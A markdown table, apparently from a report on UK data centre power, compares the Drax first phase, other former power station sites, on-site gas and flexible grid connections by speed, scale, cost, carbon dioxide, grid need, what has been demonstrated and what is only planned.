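| | Drax, first phase | Other power station sites | On-site gas | Flexible connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Target of early 2028, with full power more likely in late 2028 or 2029 | Depends on the site and the network around it | 6 to 24 months for the pipe, possibly longer for generators | Could avoid years of waiting for reinforcement |
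| Scale | Up to 100 MW | 720 MW at Ratcliffe, 1 GW at Cottam | About 100 to 125 MW per secured connection | No set limit, but tested on only 96 chips in London |
| Power cost | Grid price | Grid price, if grid-supplied | About £100 per MWh for fuel and carbon, plus equipment | Grid price, plus lost computing or backup |
| Carbon dioxide | About 110,000 tonnes | About 110,000 tonnes, if grid-supplied | 320,000 to 400,000 tonnes | About 110,000 tonnes |
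| Need for the grid | Constant | Constant, unless generators on site supply the power | None at first, often a connection later | Constant, with agreed cuts |
| Demonstrated | A 100 MW battery at the neighbouring substation | Four batteries totalling 900 MW | Seven gas connections secured, but not yet shown to be in use | Cuts of up to 40 per cent in a five-day trial |
| Only planned | The data centre and its import contract | Data centres at Didcot, Ratcliffe and Cottam | The Cardiff plant and later switches to hydrogen | 2 GW of cuts nationwide |
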